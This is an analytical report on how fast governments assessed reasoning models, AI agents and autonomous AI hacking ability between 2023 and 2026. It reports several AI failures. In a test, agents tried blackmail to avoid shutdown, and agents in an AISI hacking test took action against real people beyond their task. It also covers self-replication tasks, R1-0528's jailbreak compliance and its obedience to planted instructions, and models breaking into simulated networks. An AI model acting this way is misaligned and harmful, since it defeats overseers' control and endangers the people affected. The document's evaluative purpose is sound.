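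The January report also described weaknesses. When researchers inserted an obviously irrelevant sentence into primary-school maths problems, o1-preview's accuracy fell by 17.5%. The report also cited evidence that errors accumulate in long problems. A model that got each step right 98% of the time would complete 82% of ten-step problems and 36% of fifty-step problems, and two studies found that real models deteriorate faster than a constant error rate would predict. The report added that a major AI company had raised its rating of its best model's biological risk from low to medium.

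That is enough for a substantive assessment, and it came 139 days after the release, well inside the nine-month baseline for a yearly document. This edition was fast partly because it relied on the developer. Most of o1's headline scores carry the asterisk that marks company sources. The edition also mainly uses the terms "inference scaling" and "chains of thought", so a keyword search for "reasoning model" would understate how informed it was.

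### o3 and the freeze date

The January report's writing period ended on 5 December 2024, late enough to cover o1-preview. OpenAI released o1 that day and announced o3 fifteen days later. If nobody had intervened, o3 would not have been covered until the next full edition in February 2026, a lag of about 410 days. The longest possible lag, for a model announced just after the writing period ended, was about 425 days.

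Bengio instead added a two-page chair's note at the front, published 40 days after OpenAI's announcement and 77 days before the public could use o3. He wrote that o3 had done far better than any earlier model on some of the field's hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. One result was a breakthrough that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. He suggested that inference scaling might overcome earlier limitations, and cited R1, then nine days old, as evidence that researchers were reducing the cost of inference scaling.

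In the note, Bengio asked readers to remember that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote their risk assessments, and footnotes in several chapters point back to it. He listed hacking, biological attacks, jobs, loss of control and energy use as areas that the trend could affect, but had no information that would confirm or rule out major new risks. He could therefore warn ministers that parts of the document might be out of date, but not which parts. By the definitions used here, this is closer to a first mention than to a substantive assessment.

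### Why one report a year was not enough

The team changed its schedule within the year. On 15 October 2025, it published the First Key Update, a shorter document between full editions (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025; date from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *First key update*, 2025). Bengio explains in the foreword that AI moves "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace", with significant changes sometimes coming within weeks.

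The chair and the two lead writers, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), gave a fuller explanation the same day in a newspaper-style article, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. They wrote that reasoning models had been a recent development with uncertain implications in January, but by October were ordinary tools that millions of people used daily, and every major developer trained its models this way. They warned that people get used to each new ability so quickly that they lose track of how fast abilities are growing, and that a reader who waits for the next big surprise may miss a year of steady gains.

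By then, the best score on FrontierMath, a set of maths problems that take experts hours or days, had risen from about 10% at the start of the year to about 25%. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert-level questions from more than 100 fields, it had risen from about 5% to about 25%. In July, models from several developers also reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the update included this about three months later.

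The extra publication did shorten the wait, but its date limited the benefit. If two publications divide a period into gaps of x and y days, the average wait for a new model that arrives at a random time is

(x² + y²) / 2(x + y)

before adding any production time. The gaps from the first full report to the update and from the update to the second full report were 259 and 111 days, which gives an average of 107 days. Without the update it would have been 185, and with an update exactly halfway it would have been 93. For o3 and R1, which arrived at the start of the longer gap, the first assessment of reasoning models with a year's evidence behind it still took 299 and 268 days. A Second Key Update followed in November 2025, but Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, devoted that one to safeguards and risk management rather than to new capabilities.

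Even a newly published assessment could rely on old evidence. Bengio and colleagues wrote in the October update that the performance of reasoning models can fall by up to 65% when testers rephrase the questions. They cited a year-old paper, published in October 2024 by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. The 65% drop in that paper was for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model that is not a reasoning model, and the testers had added an irrelevant statement rather than rephrased the questions. The drop for o1-preview was 17.5%, the correct figure given in the January edition. This is a small slip in a careful document, but a minister's adviser who read only the update would have thought reasoning models far more fragile than the evidence showed.

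The update also raised some better-founded doubts. One study found that reasoning models fail above a certain level of complexity even when they have enough computing power to continue. On a programming test designed to exclude problems that models had seen in training, the best model solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones. The writers left open whether the models really reason or match patterns in a sophisticated way, and explained in a footnote that words such as "think" describe how the models process information and do not imply a human-like mind.

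The second full edition used evidence published before December 2025. Bengio and colleagues now called reasoning systems mainstream and covered them in the opening chapter, as part of explaining what general-purpose AI is. They also discussed how cheaply the ability spreads, which had barely been an issue a year earlier. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers had produced highly capable models with as few as 1,000 such examples, so a government could no longer assume that only a handful of rich companies would have reasoning models.

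### The joint test of o1

Government laboratories could get evidence much faster, without waiting for a yearly edition. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) confirms that the American and British AI safety institutes tested a version of o1 before its release, so officials there knew the results before the public could use the model. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published the results on 18 December, thirteen days after o1 came out and 97 days after o1-preview.

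The institutes tested o1 on hacking, biology, and the development of software and AI. They compared it with o1-preview, GPT-4o and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave o1 tools and a simple program that let it act over several steps, so that they could test its actions as well as its answers.

The results were mixed. In the American institute's 40 public hacking challenges, o1 solved 18 (45%) and the best of the other models solved 14 (35%). That difference could be partly luck, although o1 did solve three cryptography problems that no other model solved. On the apprentice-level challenges in the British institute's different set of 47, o1 solved 36% and the best comparison model 46%. When the American institute tested how well the models could improve machine-learning programs, o1 scored 48% and the best of the others 49%, on a scale where 100% is the best human improvement.

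An official who read only this test could have concluded that reasoning models were a modest step. The January report, finished in the same month, gives the opposite impression because it draws on maths and science exams, where o1 was strongest. The institutes had tested o1 on practical tasks, and the version they received had trouble using tools and formatting its output. They adapted their software to help it, and warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher. Testing so early meant that they had limited time with a model OpenAI had not finished. OpenAI announced a newer model, o3, two days after the results came out.

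### From DeepSeek-R1 to an American evaluation

R1 was famous within a week, but the US government did not publish a test of it until 30 September 2025, 253 days after its release. The test was part of an evaluation of DeepSeek's models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as the Commerce Department had renamed its AI safety institute in June. American testers had pre-release access to o1 but not to R1. They could have downloaded R1 on the first day, though, so lack of access does not explain the delay.

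The lag was shorter for the two other DeepSeek models that CAISI tested. It was 125 days for R1-0528, an improved version of R1 from May, and 40 days for V3.1, released in August. The centre could evidently test a new model within six weeks once the project was under way, so most of the 253 days probably passed before anyone had made such a test a priority.

CAISI compared the three models with four American ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. It found that the best American model did better on almost every one, with the largest gaps in hacking and software engineering. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, twelve times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions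 planted in their material.

These findings are useful for a company choosing a model, but they provide little information about how reasoning had changed the risks. CAISI set out to compare Chinese models with American ones. By September, R1 was eight months old and its American rivals were newer, so the performance gap partly reflects the difference in age, although including V3.1 makes up for some of that.

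The question came from America's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, in which the White House told CAISI to study leading Chinese models, and in particular whether they repeat the Chinese Communist Party's positions or censor answers. The evaluation followed 69 days later. Britain published its AI Opportunities Action Plan on 13 January 2025, a week before R1 came out and sixteen days before the first full International AI Safety Report. Ministers could already read the two institutes' test of o1, published 26 days earlier, but not the report's broader account of reasoning models. They may have seen drafts of the report, because its British secretariat sat in their department.

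Publicity got R1 into the chair's note after nine days, but an American assessment of it took more than eight months. The less publicized o1-preview had a proper assessment in less than five months. The o1 testers had an arrangement with the developer and a release date to work towards. The R1 testers had neither, and most of the attention R1 received was about its Chinese origin.

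## How soon did they take in AI agents?

Hobbyists and companies released AI agents in stages from 2023 onwards, whereas OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 each have one undisputed release date. The lag before official assessments registered agents can therefore range from less than six months to almost three years, depending on which stage one counts as the release.

### Possible start dates

Auto-GPT, a program that ran GPT-4 in a loop, came out on 30 March 2023. It rarely did useful work, but from then on any official could see that people would try to turn chatbots into agents. Its release is therefore a fair starting point for timing the first mentions of agents in government assessments. Timing changes to government plans from the same date would be harsh, since nobody expects a government to rewrite its plans for a program that rarely works.

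On 22 October 2024 Anthropic gave outside developers a version of Claude that could operate a computer by looking at screenshots and sending back mouse movements and keystrokes. It completed 14.9% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use on which people complete about 72%. OpenAI released Operator, which used its own web browser, on 23 January 2025, and the model behind it scored 38.1% on the same test. A month later Anthropic released Claude Code, which edits a programmer's files and runs commands in a terminal. On 17 July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which combined a browser, a terminal and research tools for paying subscribers.

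Operator's release is probably the most useful of these starting dates. It meant the company behind ChatGPT was selling a general-purpose agent to the public, so officials could no longer treat agents as something for hobbyists. The choice of date has a limited effect. Counting from Claude's computer use instead would add 93 days to every lag, and counting from ChatGPT agent would subtract 175.

But these are all launch dates, and a company can sell a product long before it works well. To find out when agents began to finish long tasks, we need a measure of task length.

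### The length of task an agent can finish

The usual measure comes from METR, a non-profit that grew out of the Alignment Research Center team that tested GPT-4 for autonomy. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the results:

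P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the model succeeds half the time), and b sets how steeply the probability of success falls each time the task length doubles. For the model to succeed 80% of the time, the task must be shorter than h by a factor of 2^(1.39/b). In a hypothetical example with b = 0.6, that factor is about 5, so a model with a five-hour horizon would complete one-hour tasks about 80% of the time.

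The horizon measures how difficult the work is, not how long the agent runs, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. It also averages over very uneven results. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

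Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, had a time horizon of about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6, released some ten weeks later, reached about twelve. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best models would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this much too conservative. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the current horizon at about a working week for models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, whereas from 2019 through 2025 it took a little over six months to double.

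The release of Opus 4.5 is a reasonable date for when AI agents became able to do long tasks, because it was the first model with a measured time horizon of more than half a working day. The date is rough, partly because a model succeeds only half the time on tasks as long as its horizon, which is hardly reliable. METR also had few long tasks to test with, since only 31 of the 228 in its January suite took a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. A stricter reader might prefer the release of Opus 4.6 as the start, since even the bottom of that range is more than half a working day.

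ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling every seven months, the date when agents crossed any given threshold could therefore be wrong by about eight months, even if METR is right about the speed of progress.

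The tasks are also tidier than most real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's own November update included open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. An official who cares about office jobs could therefore conclude that AI became able to do long tasks well after November 2025. The November date is easier to defend for software, where a computer can check much of the work.

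### What officials published

Governments began testing AI agents before many were on sale. In May 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, published results for five unnamed models. Two could complete short agent tasks, such as simple software problems, but failed on tasks that needed longer plans. The joint British and American test of o1 followed in December 2024, five weeks before the release of OpenAI's Operator agent.

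The fullest British account is AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which brings together two years of tests on more than 30 models. In late 2023 the best models succeeded less than 5% of the time on software tasks that would take a human expert at least an hour. By mid-2025 they succeeded more than 40% of the time. On simplified versions of the tasks an AI system would have to perform to copy itself to other computers, the success rate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, although AISI had no evidence of models trying to copy themselves unprompted.

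AISI also measured how much the scaffold around a model matters. In late 2024, the best scaffolds built by outsiders raised the average success rate on a well-known programming test by almost 40% compared with a minimal scaffold. An official who tested only a bare model that year would have seriously underestimated what agents could do.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* is dated 18 December 2025, but some officials had seen the results earlier. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had until then shared its findings mainly within government and with AI companies.

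In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes and advises Congress, published a two-page briefing on agents on 10 September 2025. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) described current agents as "limited to specific purposes", such as software development and self-driving cars. It cited a study in which the best agent finished about 30% of software development tasks without help. It also warned that mistakes could go undetected without enough oversight, and mentioned a test in which AI agents tried to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. The briefing narrowly qualifies as a substantive assessment because it includes evidence and a conclusion about risk.

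Singapore went straight to guidance on 22 January 2026, when its digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched a framework for companies that use agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind in the world. The framework recommends technical and organisational measures to reduce the risks. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

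In the same month, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published a report on agents in which it told organisations that they remain responsible for how the agents they deploy handle personal data. The final text of the EU's AI Act defines an AI system partly by its "varying levels of autonomy", a definition that covers agents without naming them.

NIST, the American standards agency, followed with an initiative led by CAISI. Werner (2026), *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative to Promote Secure, Interoperable Autonomous Systems*, dates the launch to 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* promises that agents will work securely for their users and alongside other software. The launch only began the work, which according to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* includes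 hosting technical meetings and looking for gaps in existing standards. The international standard on AI risk management that Chris Meserole complained about took four to five years. At that pace, a first standard for agents would arrive in 2030 or 2031.

The table lists these documents alongside two from earlier sections, the UK government's *Frontier AI* and the second full International AI Safety Report. All lags are in days.

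| Document | Published | Stage reached for agents | From Auto-GPT | From Operator | From Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, *Frontier AI* | 25 October 2023 | First mention, with some analysis | 209 | 456 before | 761 before |
| AISI, first published tests | 20 May 2024 | Substantive assessment | 417 | 248 before | 553 before |
| British and American institutes, test of o1 | 18 December 2024 | Substantive assessment | 629 | 36 before | 341 before |
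| GAO, briefing on agents | 10 September 2025 | Substantive assessment, narrowly | 895 | 230 | 75 before |
| AISI, Trends Report | 18 December 2025 | Substantive assessment | 994 | 329 | 24 |
| Singapore, framework for agents | 22 January 2026 | Incorporation, voluntary | 1,029 | 364 | 59 |
| International AI Safety Report | 3 February 2026 | Substantive assessment | 1,041 | 376 | 71 |
| NIST, standards initiative | 17 February 2026 | Start of incorporation | 1,055 | 390 | 85 |

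### One report, three verdicts

The Trends Report came out 994 days, or almost 33 months, after Auto-GPT. On that count, a critic could fairly write that the British government needed nearly three years to show the public how agents were progressing. If the count starts from Operator instead, the lag was 329 days, or just under eleven months, which is a little longer than the nine-month baseline for a yearly document.

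AISI's report came out only 24 days after Claude Opus 4.5, but that gap doesn't measure how quickly AISI took in the model's capabilities. The report didn't cover Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025, because it included only models released up to October.

AISI's own tests provide a better date for long tasks, since success on hour-long software tasks had passed 40% by mid-2025. The report was published 171 days, or five and a half months, after 30 June. At least 48 of those days came after the release of the newest model in the report and were presumably spent on analysis, editing and clearance. The report's delay can therefore be correctly given as 33, 11 or 5.5 months, depending on the starting date.

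The other lags in the last column need similar care. Singapore's officials can hardly have written a framework for companies in the 59 days after Opus 4.5 came out. They were almost certainly responding to the products of early 2025 or to something older, so the short lag is a coincidence. The International AI Safety Report stopped taking evidence before December 2025, and METR didn't add Opus 4.5 to its public page until 19 December. Bengio and colleagues therefore wrote that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Two days after the report came out, Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which had a time horizon of about twelve hours. The figures aren't directly comparable, since the first is for reliable success and the second for success half the time, but a minister who read the report and then the news would have found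 them hard to reconcile.

It makes more sense to measure each stage from its own start date. Officials could mention agents once Auto-GPT existed, could be expected to assess them once a big company was selling one (Operator), and had good reason to change rules and plans once agents could do long tasks (Opus 4.5). By that standard governments did well. The UK mentioned agents 209 days after Auto-GPT, the first official tests came before Operator, and Singapore published guidance two months after Opus 4.5. But these examples show only the fastest body at each stage. The GAO was slower, giving Congress two pages on agents 230 days after Operator.

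### Naming agents and understanding them

The UK government's October 2023 paper explained how AI agents work but had no measurements to show whether useful ones were one year or ten years away. AISI's tests in May 2024 produced the first official measurements, so AISI has the stronger claim to having understood agents early.

Some later documents were still about chatbots. In July 2025 the GAO published a review of generative AI in the federal government, based on 12 agencies that had publicly reported using it in 2023 or 2024. *GAO Study Reveals Increased Generative AI Use by Federal Agencies* (Jamison, 2025) covered the review on 30 July, thirteen days after the launch of ChatGPT agent. The review may have accurately described what the agencies were doing, but reviews like this lag behind the technology because agencies choose software slowly and auditors then need time to study those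 choices. An official who relied on it to learn what AI could do would have been a year or more out of date.

The same office struggled with the change of subject in its briefing on agents six weeks later. The briefing describes agents as systems that sense, process and act, a definition that fits self-driving cars as well as Operator. It names no products. Its key takeaway, that agents were limited to specific purposes, seems inconsistent with ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI had been selling as a general assistant for eight weeks. The takeaway is easier to defend if GAO meant that agents worked well in only a few areas. The only reference listed dates from October 2024, before Operator, but the briefing also mentions the blackmail test, which was only a few months old, so GAO's analysts had clearly read newer work too.

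### Was it reasonable to wait?

The people measuring agents also had doubts about them. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon that March, said that agents could not reliably handle even fairly low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance, and that it was unclear how their rapid gains corresponded to real-world impact. Operator had failed most OSWorld tasks two months earlier, and in September GAO still gave a success rate of only 30%. Anyone writing guidance at that point would have had to guess which failures were permanent.

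*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis, dropped METR's assumption that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time its length doubles. It found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. A jump in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The leading models were roughly in the easier range during 2023 and 2024. The finding gives some further support to officials who weren't impressed by the chart then, but it also makes the climb of 2025 more impressive than it looked.

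Waiting until agents succeed most of the time is a problem because their success rate doesn't stay at 30% for long. In the invented example with b = 0.6, going from 30% to 70% on a fixed set of tasks takes 2.8 doublings of the horizon. That is 20 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, and 10 months at the current pace of one doubling every 3.6 months. If a body begins a yearly document when agents pass 50%, and its lag is the average nine months, agents will be succeeding on a large majority of those tasks by the time it publishes.

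An agent with a low success rate can still do harm, because a user can run it again. If each try has an independent 30% chance of success, five tries give an 83% chance of at least one success. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that real agents do worse than this. If a model fails every time on a third of the tasks, repetition cannot help with those. An average of 30% can also include some tasks that an agent completes every time, and an assessment that gives only the average does not show them.

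Waiting for settled evidence also delayed rules and standards, which take longest to write. Singapore avoided part of that delay by publishing its framework early and issuing an updated version on 20 May 2026, 118 days after the first, as Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* records. A voluntary text is easier to change that quickly than a binding one, so legislators had a better excuse for waiting than the agencies that only had to describe what AI agents could do.

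## How soon did they take in autonomous hacking ability?

British officials started publishing forecasts about AI and hacking more than two years before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and a government laboratory had been testing models for hacking ability since 2023. Because both forecasts and test results are on record, this capability jump is the easiest of the four to time.

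### What officials expected

The forecasts come from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises British organisations on computer security. The first, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, came out on 24 January 2024 and covered the next two years. NCSC expected AI to help attackers mostly with deception, such as phishing emails without spelling mistakes, and with sorting through stolen data. It expected AI to give skilled attackers minimal help with moving through a network after a break-in, and to give amateurs none.

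NCSC assumed that no major breakthrough in AI would happen in those two years. It stated the assumption openly and advised keeping it under review, because a breakthrough could change how attackers write malware and exploit *zero-days*, which are flaws that nobody has fixed yet. The two years ended on 24 January 2026, and Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally one month later, so the assumption lasted almost exactly as long as NCSC needed it to. NCSC meant a breakthrough on the scale of artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, clearly wasn't, although a strict reader could say the assumption failed when that model was released in September 2024 and hacking ability began to grow faster.

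NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* followed on 7 May 2025. Tech Monitor reports that Pat McFadden, the minister who presented it, called it a declassified intelligence assessment, so some officials had presumably read a version earlier. NCSC now expected the biggest change to come from AI that helps people find and exploit software flaws. It still judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027", and thought skilled people would have to stay involved.

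| Published | NCSC's judgement | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | More advanced uses of AI in attacks are unlikely before 2025 | No model could solve the AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025 |
| January 2024 | Finding flaws and moving through networks will rely on human expertise in the near term | In April 2026 the institute reported the first model to complete its simulated network attack alone |
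| May 2025 | AI will mostly improve existing techniques and increase the number of attacks | NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, which exploited familiar weaknesses |
| May 2025 | Fully automated advanced attacks are unlikely to 2027 | Two OpenAI models broke into a hardened test network without human help |
| May 2025 | In the near term, only highly capable states will get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations | Models that anyone can download were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on hacking |

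The judgement that fully automated attacks were "unlikely" looks worst, but calling it a plain failure would be unfair. British intelligence analysts use "unlikely" to mean a chance of about 25 to 35%, and NCSC warned in the same document that "technical surprise is likely". NCSC was also forecasting what attackers would develop, whereas the evidence against its judgement comes from laboratories, where testers told the models to attack and gave them network access.

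Even so, a hospital manager who read the forecast the day it came out had only eleven months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. NCSC's next forecast in the series, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which looks ahead to 2028, came out in autumn 2026, so for roughly half a year after the announcement the newest edition was the one from May 2025. According to ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026), the head of NCSC now considers AI attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure likely by 2028.

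### From the announcement to the first test

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its test results in the same month as Anthropic's announcement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* is undated, but a later AISI post, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), dates it to April. The substantive assessment therefore came at most 23 days after the announcement.

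| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic starts using an early version internally | 42 before |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model | 0 |
| April | AISI publishes its evaluation | 23 at most |
| April | UK ministers write to businesses about the threat | 23 at most |
| Between 5 and 21 May | AISI publishes a retest and its doubling times | 28 to 44 |
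| June | Five Eyes agencies publish a joint warning | 55 to 84 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use | 63 |
| 1 December | AISI reports that newer models have broken into a hardened network | 238 |

AISI used two kinds of test. In the first, *capture-the-flag* tasks, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level tasks. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete the beginner-level ones.

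Each of those tasks tests a single skill, whereas a real attack links dozens of steps across several machines. AISI had therefore built The Last Ones, a *cyber range*, or simulated network for practising attacks. It has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control of a company's network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

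Ten attempts is a small sample, so three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But the exact rate matters less here, because one complete takeover is enough to show that a model can carry one out.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone had given it access to them. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, because the range had no active defenders and few of the defensive tools that real companies use, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The model also failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, although it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network before reaching the industrial part.

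By early May, AISI had also published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it described as one of the strongest models it had tested on hacking. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, as Mythos Preview had done, so Anthropic could not keep the ability out of circulation for long by restricting its own model.

The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, took eight to twelve weeks to publish a joint view. In June their leaders issued *The AI shift in cyber risk*, which called for organisations to act quickly. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes from it: "The timeline is not years, it is months."

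Governments began changing their plans at about the same time. The United States issued an order on early access to models in June, and Britain added new cyber scenarios to its risk register in July. On 23 July AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint assessment of another model, Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack.

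### Was the jump overstated?

The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* notes that some critics thought Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview for publicity. If the critics were right, officials who waited would have lost little.

The security company XBOW had ten experts test the model independently. XBOW called it a major advance and found that it missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when it could also read the source code. But the model did less well at judgement, such as deciding whether a command was safe to run. It was also expensive. According to The Decoder, XBOW thinks an agent built on GPT-5.5 often produced equal or better results for less money when given more time.

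Anthropic was more enthusiastic. Logan Graham, who leads this kind of testing at the company and has an obvious interest in reporting strong results, said that partners had found many thousands of serious flaws within weeks, sometimes twice as many as they would normally find in a year.

Even a modest jump in capabilities puts slow assessments further behind. If, hypothetically, a model arrived seven months ahead of the trend, a yearly assessment that is nine months out of date on average would be sixteen months of normal progress behind. Readers who allowed for the usual nine months would still underestimate current capabilities by seven months of progress.

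AISI's retest in May weakened the sceptical case. AISI had received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could easily be luck, but no model had ever completed Cooling Tower before. Anthropic had not announced a new model in between, so an official who watched only for product launches would have missed the change.

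### Measuring quickly and still falling behind

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the retest. Like METR, AISI estimates a time horizon for each model, but it uses only hacking tasks and requires an 80% success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, could complete tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. Then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 performed well above both trends. AISI would not say whether they were a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

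If a document's lag is one year, current models can complete tasks 2.8 times as long as it implies at AISI's November rate (doubling every 8 months), and 5.9 times as long at its February rate (doubling every 4.7 months). For a yearly document's average lag of nine months, the factor is 2.2 or 3.8. A planner who projected a year ahead at the November rate, when the February rate was the true one, would underestimate the task length by about half, even with a perfect starting figure.

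By the same arithmetic, a body that takes one month to produce an assessment would have to publish about every seven months to keep its average lag within one doubling time of 4.7 months. NCSC's first two forecasts came out fifteen months apart.

AISI's doubling time relies partly on expert estimates of how long tasks take, because AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of them. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more. But the estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. From METR's data on software tasks, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that tested models with the help of ten security professionals, found 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. At that rate, capabilities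 grow by a factor of 4.3 during a one-year lag. These estimates differ from each other much less than any of them differs from the 8 months that AISI believed in November 2025.

AISI's estimates also reached the public late. The February figure was internal until the post in May, about three months later, and by then the newest models had already exceeded it. A minister with access to AISI's internal work would have had the better figure in time to use it, but a local council would not.

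The tests can also be too easy to measure a model's limit. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million *tokens*, the word fragments a model reads and writes, so it can compare old models with new ones. This lowers the scores, but Mythos Preview still completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. Once a model does that, the tests can show only that its limit is above twelve hours, the length of the longest task.

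AISI responded by building harder ranges in consultation with NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. It took five months to design, build and secure (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*), slightly longer than one doubling at the February rate. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then broke into it in all 12 runs, once in 5 hours and 18 minutes for about $50. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

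The lag was again short. AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release, and published the results on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI launched the model. The tested version had its safeguards against hacking switched off, so the scores reflect what the model can do rather than what an ordinary customer can get from it. But one model scored zero on the new range and two scored 100%, so the range could not measure how far the latest models' abilities exceed it.

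AISI had also lost time during the summer. In August it reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. It paused its highest-risk hacking tests while it tightened internet access and set up live monitoring. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume. The pause was surely right, but AI hacking ability was doubling every few months at the time.

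NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results at once with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to fromIT's summary of the advice, *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, NCSC now considers any organisation's cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date, a period that includes NCSC's own forecast of May 2025.

### When the attacks came

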